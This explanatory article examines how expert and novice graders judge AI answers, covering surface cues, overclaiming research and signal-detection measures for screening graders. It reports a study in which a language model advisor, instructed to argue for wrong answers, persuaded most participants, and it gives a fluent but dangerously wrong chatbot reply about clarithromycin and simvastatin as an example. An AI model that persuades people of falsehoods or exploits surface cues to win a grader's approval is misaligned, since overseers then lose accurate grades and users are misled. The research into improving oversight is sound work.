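# Domain expertise and the surface cues that mislead graders of AI answers

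## Why experts grade AI answers and what their knowledge might change

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, need to know whether the models' answers are right. A program can check some answers by running code or comparing the final number with a known one. No such program exists for most professional questions, so developers pay people to judge the answers. For subjects like medicine, chemistry or finance, they often hire people from the field, assuming that a pharmacist, for example, will notice a mistake about drugs that other readers miss. That is probably often true. But knowledge could change a person's grades in several ways, and not all of them make the grades more trustworthy.

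### What graders do and where the grades go

In the simplest arrangement, a grader reads a question and at least one answer, then marks the answer right or wrong. In other projects, graders score the answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 crowdworkers scored 29,347 model responses from 1 to 100. In still others, graders compare answers. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations, showed professionals a request from their own occupation and asked them to rank two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work. A single comparison took over an hour on average, and pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time.

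The top-ranked answer can still be wrong, since every candidate could be wrong. Rankings can also reflect qualities other than correctness. The GDPval graders often considered structure, style and aesthetics, which is reasonable for a slide deck that a client will see. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer among the 2025 models in the comparison, stood out for formatting and layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. Someone who used the ranking to find the most accurate model might therefore have picked the wrong one.

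Developers publish some grades as evaluation results and use others to train chatbots. In training by human feedback, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers graders prefer, and the developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A grader's mistake can therefore distort a published result or, if the grade is used in training, affect what the chatbot learns. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also found that reward models favoured answers with jargon or vague statements more strongly than human raters did.

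Experts also contribute their judgement through rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer should meet. For one conversation in *HealthBench*, a benchmark of medical conversations, physicians assigned five points to explaining why the patient needed insulin. Other people or another model can then use the rubric to score answers, and the scores can be used for evaluation or as a reward in training.

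### Professional graders in practice

An expert grader has tested knowledge of the answer's field or professional experience in it. A novice grader knows less about that field. Whether someone counts as a novice depends on the field and on who they are compared with. A physicist is a novice when grading an answer about antibiotics, and a second-year medical student is a novice compared with a cardiologist but not with a member of the public.

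The usual argument for hiring experts is that other people cannot see the mistakes. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) argue that an average user may not recognise an inaccuracy or the importance of a dietary restriction, and is less likely to know the latest clinical guidelines. They had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compare pairs of answers in their own fields, then had language models judge the same pairs. The models agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%, where chance would give about 50%, so they did not fully share the specialists' basis for judging. The experiment compared specialists with models, so it did not test the claim about ordinary users, which is an argument from what clinical judgement requires.

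*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the chip company NVIDIA, shows how far developers now take expert grading. It recruited 38 professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, who first had to pass a test of their knowledge of the field. Each professional invented tasks they might give a junior colleague, wrote 15 to 60 criteria for a good report, and then marked three models' reports Yes or No on every criterion, with a short justification. Each task took 10 to 20 hours. Reviewers from the same field sent work back at each stage, and at some point they marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement. The finished benchmark has 80 tasks and 7,347 marks. The best of the three models, OpenAI's o3, met only 51.6% of the criteria.

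This design leaves much less room for a polished style to raise a report's score. Only 3% of the criteria concern style, and most of the rest are narrow. One chemistry criterion is whether the report gives the pH at a certain point of a titration as 9.05, within 0.05. Almost anybody could mark that, because the expert's knowledge went into writing the criterion. If the expert left something out, a false statement on that point does not lower the report's score.

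To check the marks, Wang and colleagues had two more people with the same expertise repeat 1,127 of them. Agreement was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.912 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that the marks are consistent but weaker evidence that they are correct, because three chemists who share a misconception will also agree with one another. The check included no one from outside the field, so it can't show how much the marking, as opposed to the writing, depended on expertise. That question matters more as the marks are reused. The *ProfBench* leaderboard, which NVIDIA last updated for report-writing in June 2026, uses a language model as the judge, and NVIDIA ranks candidate judges mainly by how well they reproduce the professionals' original verdicts.

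### Why a wrong answer can look right

Suppose a woman takes simvastatin for her cholesterol, and her doctor prescribes the antibiotic clarithromycin for a chest infection. She asks a chatbot whether she can take both. In a few tidy sentences, the chatbot replies that she can take both at the usual dose. It explains that simvastatin is a statin, that clarithromycin is a macrolide antibiotic, and that macrolides have little effect on the enzyme that clears simvastatin from the body. The chatbot names both drug classes correctly, but its conclusion is wrong and dangerous. Clarithromycin strongly blocks that enzyme, so simvastatin builds up and the patient risks severe muscle damage. The claim about the enzyme would be roughly true of azithromycin, another macrolide.

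The even tone and correct terminology of this reply are surface cues. A surface cue is a feature of an answer that affects its grade without bearing on whether the answer is correct. Fluent wording, a familiar technical term, or a well-formed citation can be a surface cue. Psychologists' standard explanation for why people rely on these cues is the lens model, which Chen and colleagues apply to AI answers. According to the model, readers cannot observe the quality of an answer directly, so they have to infer it from what is visible on the page.

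Graders have some reason to rely on surface cues, because these often accompany correct answers. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A classifier that used only six superficial features of each answer, such as its length and the amount of negation and hedging, sorted true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. A grader who relied on the same features would look moderately competent on that test but would have no way to catch a false answer with the right amount of hedging.

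Language models can easily produce such answers. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Plausibility as Failure* that the basic training objective rewards probable text, and so rewards coherence and plausibility whether or not the content is true. Clumsy prose and misused terms sometimes reveal that a human writer doesn't understand the subject, but a model can write well even when it gets the subject wrong.

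How much this misleads people depends on the setting, but the effect can be large. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated the accuracy of chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Correct answers averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, a gap of less than a fifth of the spread among individual ratings. Every answer in that comparison, correct or incorrect, carried an indicator of high or low confidence, which may have blurred the difference. Chen and colleagues found that people's scores in the PRISM ratings were associated with length, formatting and refusal language at least as strongly as with text measures of the qualities they had been asked about, such as factuality. Those measures were crude, so the finding does not prove that raters ignored the facts. Oliveira and colleagues observed evaluators over three rounds of grading and found that they conflated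 separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance, and relied more on form as the tasks became denser.

Experts grade dense material, and they may also start out inclined to trust the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Confirmation bias* that even highly trained judges may assume a model is very competent, since otherwise nobody would be paying them to evaluate it.

### Protection, strictness and substitution

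Suppose there are 200 replies to questions like the one about simvastatin, 100 right and 100 wrong. Fifty of the wrong replies contain reassurance in plain, warm language with no pharmacology. The other 50 contain arguments based on drug classes, like the clarithromycin reply. Novices accept 80 of the right replies, 40 of the plain wrong ones, and 20 of the wrong ones based on drug classes, which they find harder to follow. The table shows how experts would grade the same replies under three hypotheses. All the figures are invented to make the predictions concrete.

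| Graders | Right replies accepted (of 100) | Plain wrong replies accepted (of 50) | Class-based wrong replies accepted (of 50) | All wrong replies accepted (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 80 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Experts, if protection holds | 80 | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Experts, if strictness holds | 60 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Experts, if substitution holds | 80 | 15 | 45 | 60 |

People who pay experts to grade AI answers hope that experts will tell right answers from wrong ones better than novices do, and so be misled less by surface cues. For example, a pharmacist reads a reply claiming that macrolides have little effect on the enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, remembers that clarithromycin, a macrolide, blocks it, and rejects the reply. The same pharmacist accepts a curt but correct reply, such as "No. Stop the simvastatin until you finish the antibiotic."

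Some indirect evidence supports this. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot alone and people working alone. They concluded that the participants' own knowledge probably explained part of the success, because people could answer when they knew the answer and defer to the chatbot when they did not. In a new experiment by the same team, looking things up was a poor substitute for knowledge. People without expertise researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. However, knowledge gives graders an advantage only on questions where they have knowledge that the model lacks, and there are fewer of those with each generation of models.

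Strictness is a change in how much a grader demands. A pharmacist who is used to answering for mistakes may want to see a dose and a source before accepting anything. This pharmacist rejects the clarithromycin reply because it has no source, without noticing the error about the enzyme, and rejects the curt correct reply for the same reason. In the table, strict experts accept 40 wrong replies, the same number as under protection, but only 60 right replies instead of 80. If graders saw only wrong answers, researchers could not distinguish strictness from protection, which is why they use separate statistics for discrimination (d′) and for the acceptance threshold (c).

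Asking graders for their reasons would also help, but few studies do. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) notes that research on overseeing AI systems has mostly checked whether judges reach the right verdict, and much less often whether judges who reject a flawed solution have found the actual flaw. A training set does not distinguish rejections made for the wrong reason from those made for the right one.

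The most uncomfortable possibility is substitution, in which experts resist the cues that fool novices but fall for others. The pharmacist is not swayed by warm reassurance and rejects most of the plainly wrong replies. But "statin", "macrolide" and a sentence about enzyme metabolism sound like a colleague's reasoning, and the claim about macrolides is true of a drug the pharmacist dispenses every week. The pharmacist accepts the reply because it is familiar. In practice, a hospital pharmacist would very likely catch this error, since the interaction is well known. A doctor who rarely prescribes either drug, and who remembers the drug class better than the individual drugs in it, might not. Familiar terms can also lead people to claim knowledge they do not have, which psychologists call overclaiming.

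Substitution can leave the total unchanged. In the table, experts and novices both accept 60 wrong answers out of 100, so comparing only the totals would suggest that expertise made no difference. To see the effect, a researcher has to sort the wrong answers by what makes them look right. Direct evidence is thin so far, but there are hints. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) reports that when a system supplied full citations with its answers about scholarly papers, only one of ten domain experts set out to check them. Some of the others came across false citations by accident. The group was small, and novices might have checked no more often. Still, a properly formatted citation is the kind of cue that means more to scholars than to other people.

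All three hypotheses can be true of the same graders. Suppose the experts accept 70 of the right replies, 5 of the plain wrong ones and 25 of the class-based wrong ones. Overall, they are better than the novices at telling right from wrong. They are also stricter, since they reject ten more right replies than the novices do. But they accept more of the class-based errors, 25 against 20. A developer who saw only that false acceptances had dropped from 60 to 30 would be pleased with the experts, even though 25 of the 30 wrong answers they still accept are ones that sound like pharmacology.

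## Establishing who is an expert: tested knowledge and the feeling of knowing

A researcher or employer has to decide who the experts are before asking whether experts catch more wrong answers. NVIDIA made its professionals pass a test of their field before they could work on ProfBench. Checking a candidate's degree or job title is easier, and easiest of all is asking candidates to rate their knowledge of, for example, pharmacology from 1 to 7. This rating measures self-perceived expertise, which is how knowledgeable a person feels, whereas tested knowledge is what the person can show on questions with known answers.

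To measure how far the feeling outruns the knowledge, psychologists ask people about things that don't exist.

### How the overclaiming test works

The tester lists terms from one field, most of them real and the rest invented to sound as if they belong. Participants rate how familiar each term is, and the tester counts every claim to know an invented term as overclaiming. Such a claim must be false, so the tester doesn't have to check what the participant knows, as they would for a real term like "annuity".

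The psychologist Delroy Paulhus and colleagues gave the test its modern form. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) proposed it as a way to measure how much people inflate themselves, separately from their ability. This requires two scores. *Bible Overclaiming and Intimate Partner Violence*, a study that mixed real biblical figures with fake ones, sorts responses into four groups: claiming a real item, denying a real item, claiming a fake item and denying a fake item. The Paulhus Lab calculates accuracy from how well a person distinguishes real items from fakes, and bias from the person's overall tendency to claim familiarity.

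Suppose a list has 12 real finance terms and 3 invented ones. Anna claims to know 9 of the real terms and none of the invented ones. Ben claims to know all 12 real terms and 2 of the invented ones. Anna claims 75% of the real terms and 0% of the invented ones, a gap of 75 percentage points. Ben claims 100% and 67%, a gap of 33 points. Anna is therefore better at telling real terms from invented ones, though Ben would score higher if the tester counted only real terms. Ben claims 14 of the 15 terms overall, so much of his apparent knowledge may be a habit of saying yes. Researchers usually use the discrimination statistic d′ instead of the simple gap.

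The result also depends on which ratings count as a claim of knowledge. On a five-point scale, a tester could count every rating above "never heard of it" or only the top rating, and the first rule will record more overclaiming. Percentages from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same rule and similar invented terms.

### Feeling like an expert

Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning used the test to study who overclaims. In the five studies reported in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), people overclaimed more when they thought they had more expertise.

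In the first study described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 participants rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Twelve were real, such as "Roth IRA", "inflation" and "home equity". The other three, "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit", were invented. The more people felt they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know the invented terms.

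In Studies 1a and 1b, people who felt more expert in finance overclaimed more even after actual knowledge was taken into account. The relationship therefore does not arise simply because people who know more finance have more real terms in mind for a fake one to resemble.

In Study 2, participants who felt knowledgeable about biology overclaimed biological terms in particular, and the same was true for literature and philosophy. The Association for Psychological Science's *Impossible Knowledge* gives the example of a person who feels expert in personal computers but not in Renaissance art, and who claims impossible knowledge only about computers. This makes it unlikely that the test was merely picking out boastful people, who would presumably have overclaimed in every field. A separate study, *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits*, found no link with narcissism, Machiavellianism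 or psychopathy, which is another reason to doubt that explanation. In that study's mostly young sample, age, height, gender and finger-length ratio together explained only about 4.5% of the variation in overclaiming. For someone hiring graders, a doctor's good result in cardiology is therefore weak evidence of how the same doctor will behave on dermatology questions, because overclaiming varies by field.

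In Study 3 the researchers warned 49 participants that some of the terms were made up. The invented terms included "meta-toxins" and "bio-sexual". If self-perceived experts had been bluffing to impress, the warning should have stopped them, because spotting the fakes would now be more impressive. Fradera (2015), in *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do*, reports that the participants became warier and chose "never heard of it" more readily. But as Scientific American's *You Don't Know as Much as You Think* also notes, the link between feeling knowledgeable and overclaiming did not change. With only 49 participants, the study could have missed a modest weakening of that link. Still, the result fits the view that self-perceived experts really did find the terms familiar.

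The warning resembles the standard instruction to graders that some of the answers are wrong. If grading works the same way, the instruction would make everyone reject more answers but do little to narrow the gap between those who feel most expert and the rest.

The studies so far were correlational, so something else about self-perceived experts might have caused them to overclaim. In Study 4, the researchers changed how knowledgeable people felt by randomly giving them an easy quiz about famous US cities, a difficult quiz about obscure places, or no quiz. Those who took the easy quiz felt more knowledgeable about US geography than the other groups did. Everyone then rated a list of real and invented places. All three groups recognised real places, such as Philadelphia, but the easy-quiz group was the most likely to claim to know invented ones, such as Cashmere, Oregon.

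The quizzes mainly changed how expert people felt, and that was enough to change what they claimed to recognise. An easy quiz about famous cities teaches nothing about invented ones. A few participants may have been half-remembering Cashmere, a real town in the neighbouring state of Washington, but that can't easily explain the difference between the groups, because participants were assigned to quizzes at random.

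This is a problem for anyone who recruits graders with an easy qualifying quiz. Passing it shows only that candidates know the easy material, and they may start work feeling more expert than they did before the quiz.

### Tested knowledge gives some protection

Most of the evidence in the 2015 paper concerned people who felt like experts, although Fradera's title says that experts are especially prone to overclaiming. Nine years later, the same three researchers studied the separate question of whether people who actually know more also overclaim more.

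In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) combined 17 of their own studies in a meta-analysis. The more people knew about a topic, the less likely they were to claim knowledge of made-up terms from it. Comparisons of experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology supported this finding, as did an experiment that manipulated expertise, though the researchers call the protection "modest". People who felt more expert, however, tended to claim knowledge of more made-up terms.

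The findings from 2015 and 2024 are compatible, which is easier to see in a rough equation. Let F be how expert a person feels, K how much the person knows, and O how much the person overclaims:

O = a + bF − kK − mFK

The letters a, b, k and m are constants, and the last three are positive. If two people know the same amount, the one who feels more expert overclaims more, as the 2015 result showed, as long as b is larger than mK. If two people feel equally expert, the one who knows more overclaims less. The final term reflects Atir and colleagues' finding that knowledge protected people most when they felt like experts. It also means that feeling expert increases overclaiming less in people who know more.

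Actual experts usually have both a strong feeling of knowing and high tested knowledge, so the two effects partly cancel, which may be why the protection is only modest. This also suggests that recruiters should worry most about candidates with a strong sense of expertise and a middling test score. A recruiter who used only self-ratings would rank those candidates near the top.

Even trained doctors overclaim fairly often. Malina (2025), in *WSB's Stav Atir Explains Why We Claim to Know the Unknowable*, reports a study in which about 39% of physicians claimed to know at least one nonexistent medical term. How bad that is depends on how many invented terms were on the list, because each one is another chance to overclaim. If each doctor claimed each invented term independently with the same probability, that probability would be about 15% for a list with three invented terms and about 5% for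 a list with ten. Malina reports higher figures in other fields, which is consistent with medical training offering some protection.

Atir and colleagues also found that more knowledgeable people decided more automatically whether they knew a term, and that this was associated with less false familiarity. Less knowledgeable people were more likely to deliberate, and the researchers suggest that some of them may have reasoned their way into thinking they knew the term. For example, someone with no memory of "fixed-rate deduction" might reason that "fixed-rate" is a real phrase and "deduction" is a real tax concept, and conclude that they must have come across the term somewhere.

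If this is right, telling graders to slow down and think harder should help when they use the time to recall a fact or look one up, but it may do harm when they use it to find an interpretation that makes a strange phrase sensible.

### A little training can make it worse

Atir and Dunning (2025), in *Learning More Than You Can Know*, found that introductory courses increased overclaiming rather than reducing it. After an introductory finance class, students claimed more familiarity with bogus finance terms than students in a control class did. They were also more confident that they could answer questions about those terms, even with incentives at stake. The researchers found the same effect in a class on psychology and law, where overclaiming was still elevated two years later.

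Students choose their classes, and those who enrol in finance may differ from others in ways that a control class does not account for. Atir and Dunning therefore ran two experiments with random assignment. Participants imagined working as consultants and received introductory training on either GPS or an unrelated topic. Those trained on GPS claimed to know more made-up GPS terms. They were also more confident about real GPS material that the training had not covered, even after adjusting for their test scores. The second result matters more for grading, because most wrong answers are about real things that the grader has not studied properly, rather than things that do not exist.

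Atir and Dunning trace the effect to two causes. As in the geography quiz, the training made people feel more expert. An introduction to a subject also gives people a schema, a basic outline of how its parts fit together, into which they can fit things they have never met. Somebody who has just learned that GPS receivers compare timing signals from several satellites could meet an invented term like "signal offset ratio" and immediately think of something it might mean. A person without the training has no such outline and is more likely to admit to not knowing the term.

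In 2015 the researchers used a simpler explanation, which Fradera describes as a "feeling of knowing". Real words such as "metabolic" and "retrograde" leave traces in memory, and invented words such as "meta-toxin" and "retroplex" trigger the same sense of familiarity. The schema explanation also covers cases where no part of the word is familiar but the idea seems to fit.

It is also closer to what might go wrong when a professional grades an AI answer. The chatbot's false claim fits the schema of the doctor in the clarithromycin example, who remembers the drug class better than the drugs in it. Atir and Dunning did not test this, so extending the idea from bogus terms to false claims is a guess, though a natural one.

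The GPS result seems to conflict slightly with the 2024 experiment, in which greater expertise reduced overclaiming. The amount of knowledge may explain the difference. An introduction may raise people's confidence quickly but teach them too little to notice the gaps in their knowledge, while further study may teach them enough detail to recognize a fake. Overclaiming would then rise at first and fall later, although neither paper followed the same people from beginner to specialist. If overclaiming does follow this pattern, the riskiest graders would be people who have taken an introductory course or a short training module, including specialists grading a neighboring field who took its introductory course years ago and still feel competent in it.

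### Familiar company

Whether people claim to know an invented term also depends on the real terms listed with it. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning varied those real terms in another 2025 paper. According to the journal's summary (OBHDP, 2025), people were more likely to claim to know the invented finance terms "rule of dividend yield" and "reversed index" when they appeared among well-known terms such as "bond", "debt" and "annuity" than among harder ones such as "hurdle rate" and "realized volatility".

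In Atir's account of the seven studies, Studies 1 to 4 established the effect and Studies 5 to 7 examined the reason for it. People who recognise most of a list infer that they know the topic, and therefore that they must know the remaining terms. A fake term is then harder to spot among familiar words, though a reader might expect it to stand out. The same process occurs in the geography quiz, but here the familiar terms on the list take the place of the easy questions.

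If an AI answer about statins opens with three statements every pharmacist knows, a pharmacist may feel competent to judge the fourth, even if it is about an interaction they have never looked up. Many chatbot answers open with the basics, but the experiments used lists of terms, so it is unknown whether connected prose has the same effect.

A test list with many easy terms will therefore produce more overclaiming than a list of obscure ones, even if the same people take both. So all candidates should see the same list, or lists of matched difficulty.

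### Does self-reported study predict resistance?

The overclaiming experiments measure claims about terms. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to grading, because it tested whether people who report more study of a subject are less easily misled by a fluent but mistaken AI. The study gave participants 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether the string for a higher or a lower note on a cello carries more tension. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually a language model, that was instructed to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was true.

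In the experiment where participants never learned which answers were correct, the model argued for the wrong answer four times in a row with some of them. It then persuaded those participants on a fifth question 89% of the time. The fifth question was the one the participant had felt least sure about, which made persuasion easier. When Jones and colleagues instead chose questions that people had answered correctly and confidently, a model with the same record of errors still succeeded 48% of the time. The conditions without feedback are the relevant ones for graders, who usually aren't told the right answers.

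At the end, participants rated how much they had studied physics, logic and probability, formally or on their own, from "None" to "Advanced", which meant a college major or professional work. These ratings only weakly predicted how well people had done before they spoke to the advisor. If the coefficient is the change per step on the five-point scale, each step predicted accuracy about two percentage points higher, on questions where average accuracy was close to 50%.

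Reported study did not detectably predict resistance to the advisor in physics (p = .65), in logic (p = .92) or in the pooled data (p = .40). In probability, people who reported more study were slightly easier to persuade (p = .036), but this may well be chance given the number of tests.

This finding should worry recruiters who rely on asking about background, but it is weak evidence about real experts. Only 3% of the ratings were "Advanced". Most participants were psychology undergraduates, and the researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong. A study with so few specialists could not have shown that specialists resist, even if they do. Participants also reported how much they had studied rather than taking a test, so the finding doesn't show whether tested knowledge would have predicted resistance.

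Some other characteristics did predict how easily people were persuaded. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, by about four percentage points for each standard deviation on the questionnaire. So were people who began with the right answer and felt sure of it. Among people who were initially correct, the model's estimated success rate fell from 82% for those who were 50% confident to 60% for those who were 90% confident. But confidence is a poor way to choose graders, because 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Experts may be better at knowing when they are wrong. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024) studied this question in three fields.

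### A screening procedure for graders

The evidence supports testing candidates' knowledge directly and using invented terms as a supplement. None of these studies tested a complete hiring procedure, so the one below is a proposal based on their results.

1. Define the field as narrowly as the answers. If graders will judge replies about drug interactions, test drug interactions, since overclaiming varies by field.
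2. Ask candidates to rate their own knowledge before they take any test. A test could raise or lower the rating.
3. Give them a supervised test with known answers, including hard questions. This measures tested knowledge and should count for most.
4. Give them a list of real and invented terms, with plenty of less common real ones. Have two specialists search for each invented term first, because an accidental resemblance to something real would punish the candidate with the better memory.
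5. Ask for a one-sentence definition of several terms that the candidate claimed. Malina quotes Atir's advice to people who are unsure whether they know something, which is to take the extra step of testing themselves. A definition forces them to take it.

The table shows four invented candidates for work on drug interactions.

| Candidate | Self-rating (1 to 7) | Knowledge test (of 20) | Real terms claimed (of 30) | Invented terms claimed (of 10) |
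|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 4 | 17 | 24 | 1 |
| Martin | 7 | 17 | 29 | 5 |
| Helen | 7 | 9 | 26 | 6 |
| Omar | 3 | 9 | 12 | 0 |

A recruiter who looked only at the self-ratings would hire Martin and Helen. Priya is the best choice, since she has the joint highest test score and claimed to know only one invented term. Martin knows as much as Priya but says yes too easily. He might do well if the project requires graders to write down a reason for every acceptance. The procedure exists to screen out candidates like Helen. Omar claimed none of the invented terms, and admitting ignorance is a good habit in a grader, but he still shouldn't get the job because he doesn't know enough pharmacology to judge whether an answer is right.

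Small differences in how many invented terms candidates claim to know mean very little. A candidate who would claim 20% of such terms in the long run has about an 11% chance of claiming none on a list of ten, and a 12% chance of claiming four or more. With only three invented terms, as in the original finance study, the chance of claiming none is 51%. Three terms can be enough to show a pattern across a hundred people, but not to rank two applicants. Ten are enough to flag someone like Helen for a closer look, but a recruiter who wants finer distinctions needs a much longer list.

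Candidates will also learn about the trick. The warning study suggests that they would then claim to know less overall, but the most self-assured would still claim more than the rest, so the list would keep some of its value. The recruiter would have to compare candidates who had all received the same warning.

The larger limitation is that recognising a false term is different from catching a false claim. The overclaiming test is most relevant when an answer includes something invented, such as a fictitious drug trial or paper. A grader who finds the name vaguely familiar may let it through, and the test roughly measures that tendency. But many wrong answers contain nothing invented. Every term in the clarithromycin reply is real, and the mistake is in how the reply connects them.

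A pharmacist could reject every fake term on the list and still accept that reply because they don't know one fact about clarithromycin. To find out whether candidates will catch such errors, a recruiter has to give them short answers with planted errors made entirely from real terms and ask them to point to the wrong sentence.

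## Measuring discrimination apart from readiness to accept

When a recruiter gives candidates answers with planted errors, the share of wrong answers a candidate catches doesn't show whether they can tell right answers from wrong ones. A candidate could catch every wrong answer by rejecting all the answers without reading them. Strict graders, like the pharmacist who rejects any reply without a source, do a milder version of this.

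Overall accuracy doesn't separate discrimination from readiness to accept, because it depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that 1% of people have. A doctor who tells every patient that they are healthy will be right 99% of the time without being able to diagnose anything. Likewise, a grader who accepts everything is 90% accurate when 90% of the answers are right.

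A fair score needs both the share of right answers that the grader accepts (A_right) and the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts (A_wrong, the false acceptance rate). Signal detection theory turns these two rates into one number for discrimination and another for the acceptance threshold.

### From acceptance rates to d′ and c

Researchers developed signal detection theory in the mid-20th century. A typical application is a radar operator deciding whether a dot on the screen is an enemy ship. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying the theory to people who check AI outputs, because how well they detect errors is separate from how readily they report them.

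Under the theory, each answer gives the grader an impression of how right it is. Right answers seem more right on average, but a badly worded right answer can seem less right than a convincing wrong one. Plotted on a single scale, the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. The grader accepts every answer that falls above some point on the scale, called the acceptance threshold. Because the curves overlap, no threshold accepts all the right answers and rejects all the wrong ones, and raising it rejects more of both.

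Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is measured in the same units from the midpoint between the peaks. It is 0 for a grader whose threshold is at the midpoint, positive for a stricter grader, and negative for a more lenient one.

Nobody can observe a grader's impressions directly, but the acceptance rates reveal where the threshold lies on each curve. The function z does the conversion. It takes a share, such as 84%, and gives the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, counted in standard deviations from the mean. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Most spreadsheet programs can calculate it. The formulas are:

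d′ = z(A_right) − z(A_wrong)

c = −½ [z(A_right) + z(A_wrong)]

Many papers call A_right the hit rate and A_wrong the false-alarm rate. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) also uses these terms and applies the same formulas to language models deciding when to act.

Suppose a novice accepts 85% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Since z(85%) is 1.036 and z(60%) is 0.253, d′ is 0.78 and c is −0.64. The table compares this novice with two other invented graders.

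| Grader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 85% | 60% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.64 |
| Stricter novice | 65% | 35% | 65% | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Expert | 70% | 25% | 75% | 1.20 | 0.08 |

The stricter novice catches 65% of the errors instead of 40%, but also rejects 35% of the right answers instead of 15%, and is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The expert catches 75% of the errors and rejects fewer right answers than the stricter novice does. An employer who looked only at errors caught would attribute the whole rise of 35 percentage points from the original novice to the expert to knowledge, even though persuading the novice to be stricter would have produced 25 of those points.

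### Teachers checking an AI judge

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) provides real figures to try the formulas on. The paper describes an AI system, also called EduPanel, that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience first scored 12 videos themselves on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw EduPanel's scores, with its reasons, and rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5. The researchers had replaced some of the scores with ones at least two points away from the original, which left 26 usable planted errors. The participants knew that the system could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores.

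If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as a rejection, these experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the sound scores. They therefore accepted 56% of wrong scores and 90% of right ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about −0.72. They discriminated almost as well as the invented expert who catches 75%, and caught fewer errors mainly because they were much readier to accept. With the same d′ and a c of 0, they would have caught about 71% of the errors but wrongly rejected about 29% of the sound scores.

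Some of that leniency comes from the researchers' cut-off, which counted a rating of 3, the middle of the scale, as acceptance. Counting it as rejection would have caught more errors, rejected more of the sound scores, and raised c, even with every participant's ratings unchanged. When graders use a scale, c depends on the cut-off as well as on the grader.

The catch rate also rose with the size of the error, from 29% for scores that were two points off to 41% for three points and 55% for four. With false alarms at 10% throughout, d′ comes to 0.73, 1.05 and 1.41. So d′ depends on the set of errors as well as the grader, and a value measured on easy errors is a poor guide to performance on hard ones. The calculated c also changes, from −0.92 for the smallest errors to −0.58 for the largest, although the participants had no separate threshold for large errors, because the midpoint between the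 curves moves when they are further apart. A difference in c between sets of different difficulty therefore may not reflect a change in readiness to accept.

The experiment had no novice group, so it can't show how much the participants' expertise helped them. It also gave knowledge of the subject little chance to matter, because Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that people could not check from the video alone. One unplanted error suggests how such knowledge might have helped. A video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, said that DNA is copied in prophase I, when it is copied before meiosis begins. EduPanel flagged the mistake. All 12 participants had accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored the video on their own, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge. The participants were experts in teaching, but many of them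 probably didn't know enough biology to catch this error.

A single researcher also decided the correct scores after seeing the AI's commentary, which could have biased the answer key towards the AI. Dong and colleagues repeated the analysis with four other ways of setting the key, and their measure of error detection hardly changed.

### What expertise changes in images and fingerprints

Studies with both experts and novices are more common in fields where people judge images. In these studies, "yes" may mean "this is cancer" or "these prints match", so the meaning of c's sign depends on the task. A negative c means that people readily report cancer in a cancer study, but that they readily approve answers in grading.

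Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes*, asked 37 undergraduates and 19 pathologists whether white blood cells in images were cancerous. The undergraduates had a short training session first. When the instructions stressed accuracy, discrimination (d′) was 1.45 for the undergraduates, 2.22 for pathologists with fewer than four rotations in blood pathology, and 2.73 for those with at least four. Their thresholds were −0.07, −0.41 and −0.16, in the same order, and Trueblood and colleagues concluded that experience improved discrimination but did not change the threshold. The less experienced pathologists seem readier to call a cell cancerous, but there were only ten of them. With one second per image instead of five, the undergraduates' d′ fell to 1.22. The pathologists' scores fell too, but not by enough to rule out chance.

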